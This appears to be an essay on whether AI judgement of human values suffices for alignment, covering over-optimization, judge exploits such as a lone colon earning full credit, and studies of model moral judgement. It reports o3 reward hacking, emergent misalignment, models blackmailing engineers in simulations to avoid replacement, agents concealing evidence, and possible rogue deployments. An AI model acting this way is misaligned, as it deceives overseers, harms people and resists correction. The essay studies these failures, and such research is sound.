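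The first commenter answered that nobody has to build a planner that way. Modern image generators combine a model of what realistic pictures look like with a scorer that only steers between them, and an AI could choose plans in the same way. The second commenter agreed that this works for faces, but said it gives up some quality to keep the results typical. They predicted that a generator trained on pictures without faces and then steered towards faces would produce distorted results. They also argued that most good futures would look very strange to people today, so an AI that kept to familiar plans couldn't reach them.

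I think Grace was right that a network can learn a complicated concept without dropping essential parts, and Soares was right that we can't infer from this what happens when something maximizes the concept. How much that matters depends on the task. Getting Alice to hospital despite a flat tyre doesn't require a plan unlike any people have seen, but redesigning civilization might. A participant who defended Grace also said it isn't obvious that alignment requires a scorer that can withstand an opponent of unlimited ability.

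### How a search finds the scorer's mistakes

Over-optimization means pushing a score so high that the thing it was supposed to measure gets worse. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. Suppose an agent considers many plans and picks the one with the highest score, where

score = real value + the scorer's error

The highest-scoring plan is likely to be good, overrated by the scorer, or both. If real values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the highest score is error. The highest-scoring of 10 plans has a score of about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 has a score of about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Searching more plans therefore still finds better ones, even though their scores overstate their value.

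The result can be very different when errors are rare but large. Suppose the scorer misjudges one plan in a million and is exactly right about the rest. The correctly scored plans are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The misjudged plan scores 101 but is really worth −1,000.

| Plans considered | Chance that they include an exceptional plan | Average score of the winner | Average real value of the winner |
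|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 91 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 100.1 | −5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100.6 | −595 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 101 | −1,000 |

Developers who checked this scorer on 1,000 random plans would almost certainly find no mistakes. They also couldn't spot the problem from the winning plan's score, which keeps rising as the results become disastrous. The outcome of a hard search depends on the scorer's worst overestimates, which can't be inferred from its average accuracy. Barnett's evidence about GPT-4 mostly concerned its answers to ordinary questions, so it is much better evidence of average accuracy than of the worst overestimates.

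*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* gives a reason to expect large overestimates. In its thought experiment, a superintelligent AI designs a future universe that will pass people's inspection while being as bad as possible in every other way. The inspection includes people's values, their follow-up questions and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. All of that is still much simpler than a universe, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things. The thought experiment uses a malicious designer only to show that such worlds exist. An unrestricted search for the best-looking future could pick one by accident.

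If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world and an inspection records only 100 of them, then 2^900 different worlds look the same to the inspectors. Most of those worlds may be fine. As with counts of possible goals, we can't tell from the number of bad worlds how often a particular search will find one.

The argument also applies much less to a limited search. According to *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an agent that satisfices, accepting an option that is good enough, doesn't have the same problem. In the table, an agent that stopped after 1,000 plans would get nearly all the available value and hardly any of the risk. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the developers don't know how rare the exceptional plans are.

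Carlsmith has discussed the more general worry, called extremal Goodhart, that two goals may agree closely in familiar situations but disagree about the extreme outcomes a powerful optimizer can reach. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal might then score no better on the right one than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, since someone would still have to explain when and why the goals stop agreeing.

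### What happened when developers tried it

Developers have trained language models on the judgements of other models for years, so part of this already happens in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. People couldn't have graded all the answers, so a large reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, to imitate its preferences, and then optimized a language model against the imitations.

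The imitations' scores kept going up, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the one with the best score, the results closely followed a simple formula:

real improvement = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the improvement peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. That is good news for Barnett's plan, since today's models are much better judges than the ones in the experiment, but the decline still occurred with the larger reward models.

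Anthropic tried something close to the plan before GPT-4 came out. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a language model compare answers for harmfulness using a list of written principles, then trained an assistant on its choices instead of human ones. The assistant was less harmful than one trained on people's comparisons. But when the researchers trained it for too long, it became too harsh, or added stock phrases to most of its replies to hostile questions, assuring people that they were valued and cared for. Such a phrase can be kind in a single reply but becomes absurd when repeated, and the scorer could not detect the repetition because it scored each conversation separately.

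More recent work often breaks the judgement into smaller parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) gave an AI judge a separate checklist for each question, with items such as the warning signs that a good medical answer should mention. On a benchmark of health questions, models trained this way did up to roughly 30% better than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. Checklists make the judge's task easier, but they bring back a problem from the burning-building example, because an answer can satisfy every item and still be bad in a way that nobody listed.

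*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a real version of Kokotajlo's text that fools the scorer. Language models that judged answers by comparing them with the correct one often gave full credit to replies containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." In one training run, the model being trained had learned to write only these openings. The researchers then trained a new judge with empty openings among its examples of bad answers, which nearly eliminated the errors on the tricks they tested. Like the patches on the Outcome Pump, this fixes the failures that people have noticed.

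Even without any tricks, an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly, yet the language model it trains will improve extremely slowly if almost everything that model is likely to write gets the same score. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can produce greater improvement in the same amount of time. So the ability to tell good outcomes from bad, which Barnett saw in GPT-4, isn't quite the same as the ability to train another system.

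These failures were mostly harmless, and people could see that something had gone wrong. Developers can stop training early, limit how far the model moves from its starting point, or keep correcting the scorer as the model finds new ways to exploit it. These remedies work better when someone can recognize a bad result that the scorer has missed. In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs can recognize bad results almost perfectly. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that anyone could build a rating system for alignment with so few exploitable flaws.

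People may also be unable to judge the work reliably once the tasks are hard enough. A commenter in the discussion about faces pointed out that an AI could give its judges a Potemkin village, something that looks like success to them. To prevent this, developers have to make deceiving the judges at least as hard as doing the job. Wentworth and Christiano traced a long disagreement to a similar question, whether evaluating work is easier than producing it when the evaluator is good but not close to perfect. If it is easier, human-level judges could supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves, and Barnett's plan looks much better.

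### How good does the judgement have to be?

Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought GPT-4 roughly met it, in the sense that the model could predict the preferences people would consciously express with little time to think. He expected these predictions to work as a goal for now but to fail under much stronger optimization, because the goal has to be more exact as the optimizer gets more powerful.

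David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly argued that the same AI, with the same slightly wrong values, might be safe as a chatbot and dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit the difference between its values and ours. But Linch thought a system with good values in text would probably do well elsewhere too. If Krueger is right, "as good as a human" isn't a complete standard, because how good a system's judgement must be depends on how hard it searches and what it can do.

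#### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most demanding standard is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposed idealized target. In a 2008 passage that a commenter quoted to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future will contain, and would need real moral arguments to settle them. Labelled examples therefore can't fully convey what "good" means. The commenter inferred that working out the idealized answer would be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries, and thought GPT-4 was far from able to do it. The commenter also wasn't sure that CEV was a coherent idea.

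Soares proposed testing for this kind of thinking with a model that has seen no data from after 1990. The model could pass by inventing CEV or something like the related proposals of Christiano and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which also specify a way of finding the answer instead of the answer itself. The cut-off matters because a model trained on the modern internet can repeat what it has read about CEV.

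Soares thought people arrive at such ideas after seeing how hard it is to name directly what is worth optimizing for. He would have counted it as at least some evidence if a model arrived at them alone, because it would have noticed the difficulty for itself. But that would be evidence of insight rather than sound judgement. A model could pass this test and still give a high score to a disastrous plan, and one that failed might still be a good judge of whether an agent had harmed anyone while curing a patient.

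It is also unclear whether any person could meet a standard this strict. Carlsmith points out that nothing in the argument from extremal Goodhart is specific to machines, so it should also apply to people with slightly different values. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future is an eternity spent repeating a single perfect experience, and Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that. Two utilitarians who disagreed slightly about the best kind of pleasure could each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Even one person's values might change a little after they read a book or fell in love.

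Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do much better than the argument suggests, which would be a reason to doubt that small differences in values are always so destructive. The comparison also highlights the argument's assumption that a single agent will reshape the entire future to fit its own values. If nobody could be trusted to do that, it might be easier to avoid giving any system so much control than to improve the scorer's judgement.

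#### A system that accepts correction

The participant on MIRI's side who thought a corrigible AI would be good enough guessed that it takes many fewer bits to specify than an AI that acts like a trustworthy human, which in turn takes many fewer than CEV. On this view, MIRI's pessimism doesn't depend on demanding superhuman ethics. But the participant thought that even corrigibility was a large target, and that training an AI to be highly competent and efficient works against its willingness to accept correction.

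Barnett noticed that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence, or copy alignment researchers into computers, than build a general AI from scratch. The enhanced or copied people wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement either, so Barnett asked how this preference fitted the claim that human judgement wasn't enough. Vaniver answered that Yudkowsky saw it as the least bad option, partly because people have some experience of teaching values to other people. That is a reason to trust humans more than a model whose answers are equally good, but in giving it Vaniver concedes that the first step doesn't require anything like CEV.

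Another commenter separated two jobs people often have in mind. One is to align an AI just capable enough to do alignment research, so that further work tends to correct its remaining faults. The other is to align an AI far more intelligent than people. For the first job, a scorer with roughly human judgement could be useful if the agent's search is limited and people can still check its work. For the second, the experiments so far give little reason to trust any model's judgement as the only target, because they all depended on a better judge to notice when the scores no longer measured what they were meant to.

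## Do today's models act on the values they understand?

Unlike a scorer, an agent has to act on its judgement as well as judge well, and people disagree about whether any language model acts on its judgement. In the comments under Barnett's post, Turner challenged Yudkowsky's view that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them. Turner asked how anyone knew this and what it would mean for it to be true or false. He also asked what people knew about a network's inner motives that would make them more likely to say this if it were true than if it were false.

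### How anyone could tell

LessWrong user Max H would readily accept that a complete computer emulation of a human brain had preferences, but doubted that anything much less capable than a person had them in a meaningful sense. Max H thought that calling a model a predictor is mainly a reminder that the network outputs only probabilities for the next token, and that programmers decide how to use them. But a brain outputs only nerve signals, and we can't tell from that fact what its owner wants.

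Turner replied that he knew of no good grounds for saying that GPT-4 only predicts, rather than chooses or wants, though he wasn't claiming that it was motivated the way people are. He argued that if developers can train a model to flatter people less, they have real evidence that they can influence its motives.

Kovarik thought the issue was how robustly models care, and would become more hopeful if developers could build, without extra filters, a model that nobody could talk into breaking its rules.

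Situations where a model can tell what people want, but its training or instructions favour something else, are a better test than everyday helpfulness, which both views predict. Even then, bad behaviour can have several causes, sometimes at once. The model may not have understood what people wanted, its developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, or the model may have understood without this affecting what it did.

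### How well models judge

Some of the strongest evidence that models understand people comes from their predictions about everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, made by combining 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings. It collected ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate each behaviour was in its setting, on a scale from 0 to 9, and had GPT-4.5 predict the average ratings. The model's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

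The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average view while the participants gave their own. A participant who knew exactly what most people think of kissing at the cinema, but personally disliked it, would have scored badly. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people were thinking of hymn books. Developers who used several models to check one another's judgements could easily miss errors like this.

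On explicitly moral questions, the best models match the majority human judgment about as often as another person would. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models 500 short cases, with three people judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority 88% to 89% of the time. People agreed with one another 88% of the time, but matching a majority is easier than matching one person. If people judge each case independently, a fourth person would match the majority between 88% and 93% of the time, so the models are near the bottom of that range.

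The researchers also compared the principles that people and models chose as their reasons. In the common-sense morality cases, a person's choices and a model's overlapped by 0.35 on average, where 1 would mean identical choices. But people's choices overlapped with one another's by only 0.42, so most of this disagreement also occurs among people. The leading models overlapped with one another much more, at 0.69. As Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

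*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar pattern with a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the doctor's character across these versions much as people did, but rated the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

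Some of the more pessimistic results come from MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. The best models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked models to write the checklists themselves. Three leading models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, so the models evidently knew about many considerations that they had left out of their answers. However, four much smaller models scored 81% to 86%, which suggests that the task was fairly easy or that the AI judge comparing the checklists was generous. Listing considerations is also easier than deciding which should prevail.

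### Where the judgements break down

If builders rely on a model's verdicts, those verdicts shouldn't depend much on how somebody tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used an AI to rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict, then collected verdicts from four models. Small edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about what you would expect from asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

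The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. Across three formats, a model gave the same verdict on a case only 35.7% of the time. Some of this inconsistency may be measurement error, because one format produced free-form advice that another AI had to sort into categories, and two people sorting the same advice agreed only 66% of the time. People's verdicts probably also depend on how a case is presented. But a developer using a model as a value function has to choose a format, and these results suggest the choice would affect many of the scores.

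Older and smaller models sometimes missed the point of a case entirely. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) edited a few words in 30 moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning a lot. They collected ratings from 374 people and four models, including GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

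| Scenario (original / reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.9 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

On the original wordings, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's. The rewordings show that some of this agreement came from recognizing familiar sentences. The instructions warned the models that surprising words were not mistakes, so they are unlikely to have taken the odd wordings for typing errors. This was a failure of understanding, and it doesn't show whether a model that understood the sentences would care. The study also tested weak models, not the leading ones of its time.

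Other failures are harder to classify. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), GPT-4o gave in to appeals to moral authority 56% of the time when it could reason at length, compared with about 10% at baseline. The model could evidently reach a different verdict without the pressure, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure well. Training may have rewarded it for agreeing with people. More charitably, deferring to someone who seems to know better is often sensible, and the model may have been bad at telling when.

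Models can also be more cautious than the people they are supposed to resemble. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' advice with the top replies on an online forum, including on 153 posts where at least 70% of commenters favoured leaving the relationship. Many of these posts described abuse or infidelity. The models were less likely to recommend leaving, and the gap widened as more commenters agreed on it. Developers may have trained the models to avoid drastic advice, in which case the problem is the training objective. But people on forums don't have to live with the results of their advice, so the models' caution may sometimes be better.

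### Barnett's forecast

In 2023, Barnett predicted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He was right about ordinary situations described in words. The best models predict social norms better than nearly anyone, and they agree with majority moral verdicts about as often as another person might.

The forecast is less accurate if it covers every kind of case. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), agreement with human votes on a set of dilemmas ranged from 62% to 88%, depending on the model. Barnett also expected people to show models pictures, but Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 test of social norms in first-person video, EgoNormia, on which the best models then available still scored far below people. The phrase "as reliably as people" also doesn't specify which people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports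 that most models give more weight than the average American to values associated with liberals, and that more capable models differ more from the average.

These exceptions would matter if Barnett and MIRI had agreed on a bet, but today's models still have much of the knowledge that Barnett said they would have. Their behaviour as agents is a better test of whether that knowledge affects what they do.

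### Cheating on tests

The clearest cases of models knowing what people want but not acting on it come from programming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, describes OpenAI's model o3 reward hacking on tasks in software development and AI research. This means o3 got high scores by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a very fast program, but it submitted one that fetched the answer the scoring software had already calculated.

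METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. On a separate, smaller set, the rate was around 30%, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher there because o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made its flaws easier to find. Those tasks may also have been harder.

After o3 had produced the plan to fetch the answer, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Telling o3 to solve a task the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way, though people occasionally cheated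 in other ways.

In several cases, o3 could say that it was failing to do what its designers wanted. This differs from older examples of reward hacking, such as a program METR mentions that learned to play a boat-racing game. That program didn't know what a boat or a race was, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted something else.

There are some reasons for caution about the ten answers. A model might work out that a plan was dishonest only when asked, and on some other tasks o3 insisted that its exploits were fine. METR also considers it possible that o3 treated the tasks as puzzles in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and grants that the story about scientists was probably still recognizable as a test. But the puzzle explanation is less plausible where the instructions explicitly prohibited cheating.

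So the cheating mostly didn't come from a lack of knowledge. METR attributes it to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, as cheating often does. If so, the developers chose a flawed objective, and training then produced a model that didn't act on its own judgement of what users wanted. This is a difficulty for both sides of the argument about GPT-4. Barnett could say that a better scorer would have prevented the problem, but the network that cheated could already recognize cheating. MIRI's researchers could argue that they had predicted a system that knows what people want but doesn't care. However, o3 seems to have learned roughly what its developers rewarded, which suggests that training can instil a disposition fairly reliably.

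Developers could have a monitoring model identify cheating and penalize it during training. METR expects this to reduce cheating somewhat, but also to teach models to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It would prefer that developers use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them. METR considered the cheating it observed fairly harmless, partly because o3 was quite open about what it was doing.

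### When a bad lesson spreads

Other experiments show how easily training can change a model's behavior without removing its knowledge. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI with bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They trained models on wrong or correct answers to 6,000 questions in each subject, and only the wrong answers made a model broadly malicious. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, a model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than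 absurdly wrong advice.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, to examine the model. From about 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly affected the malicious behaviour. One of these was most active on text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the damaged models made them behave better. Some of the reasoning models rewarded for bad answers wrote about having a "bad boy" persona.

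Training on only about 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That would be very surprising if the bad training had destroyed the model's understanding of right and wrong. It seems more likely that the training changed which of several familiar characters the model plays.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening single features produced malicious answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing them brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies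 the relevant pattern in a model even before any harmful training.

The researchers deliberately chose a bad objective in these experiments, so the results don't show that ordinary training goes wrong. They do show that a model's good conduct can be shallow in the way Kovarik worried about, since a few thousand examples about car repair can overturn it. If good and bad conduct each form a coherent character, though, developers don't have to instil every value separately, and Yudkowsky's concern about how much has to go into an AI's preferences becomes less serious. But one mistake can then affect all of a model's values at once.

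Yudkowsky and Soares could answer, as they did with the sea captain, that the network has only changed roles. The experiments can't rule this out, but it is unclear what behaviour the actor behind the characters would explain that the characters don't already explain. Turner's question about how anyone knows applies here too.

Learning to reward hack can also lead to other kinds of misaligned behavior, though the results vary. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no broad malice. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became clearly more misaligned around the time they began to hack, while those that never learned to hack did not.

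The same study tested two ways to stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. The first was to train the model with prompts that presented the hacks as acceptable, which kept its misalignment about as low as in models that never hacked. The second was to train it beforehand on made-up documents meant to convince it that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model came to state this belief and defended it in debate, but the documents did not prevent the misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about an action can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from taking that action. The results also make it less likely that the spread comes simply from lacking the right beliefs.

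### Blackmail in an imaginary company

Anthropic found worse behaviour when it gave models conflicting goals. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4 described a simulation in which the model read emails implying that a new system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to the card as quoted in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*.

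Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional companies. The models could send emails and read sensitive information, and had only harmless business goals. According to the study's highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models either faced replacement or learned that the company's plans conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct in at least some cases. VentureBeat put the highest blackmail rate at 96%.

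These models normally refuse harmful requests, so they had the relevant knowledge. In an announcement reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The results recall Soares's argument that a capable broom would resist shutdown.

The simulations were artificial, however. Anthropic deliberately removed the ethical ways of achieving the goal, and noted that models generally preferred those when they were available. At the time, it knew of no comparable case in real use. A scenario with a threat, an affair and an email account also resembles the start of a story about blackmail, and a model trained on fiction might simply have continued the story.

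I think this explains some of the behaviour, but the results still aren't reassuring. Failing at the task was an acceptable option, and a person who cared about the engineer would probably have taken it. And if a model acts out a blackmail story whenever its real surroundings resemble one, it harms the engineer just as much as if its malice were sincere. We can learn little from the high rates about how often this would happen in an ordinary office, since Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke it.

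### What newer models do

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of internal models doing actual work as agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Some of the behaviour behind this conclusion resembled o3's. In Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and then tried to remove the evidence, while an Anthropic agent used a loophole after its instructions had ruled out cheating. The OpenAI agent may have ignored the instruction by mistake, but its attempt to hide this is much harder to explain that way. METR's researchers nevertheless doubted that the models could conceal rogue activity on a large scale.

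### Tests of weak models and strong ones

Both good and bad results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave well because it expects people to be watching, or it might cheat or blackmail someone because it thinks the situation is a game.

A more basic limit is that present models can rarely gain much by misbehaving. Suppose one model avoids blackmail because it cares about the victim, and another avoids it because it expects to get caught. They would behave the same way in every test where they would probably get caught. They would differ once they were capable enough to get away with it, but nobody can safely test that. So a low rate of improper actions today is good evidence about similar models on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about a system with many more options.

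Bad behaviour in current models doesn't settle the question either. Developers might correct the faults that make models cheat before building much stronger models. Retraining on a few hundred examples could restore GPT-4o's good conduct, but GPT-4o had no way to resist it. We don't know whether the same method would work on a model that understood the purpose of the examples and wanted to keep its current goals.
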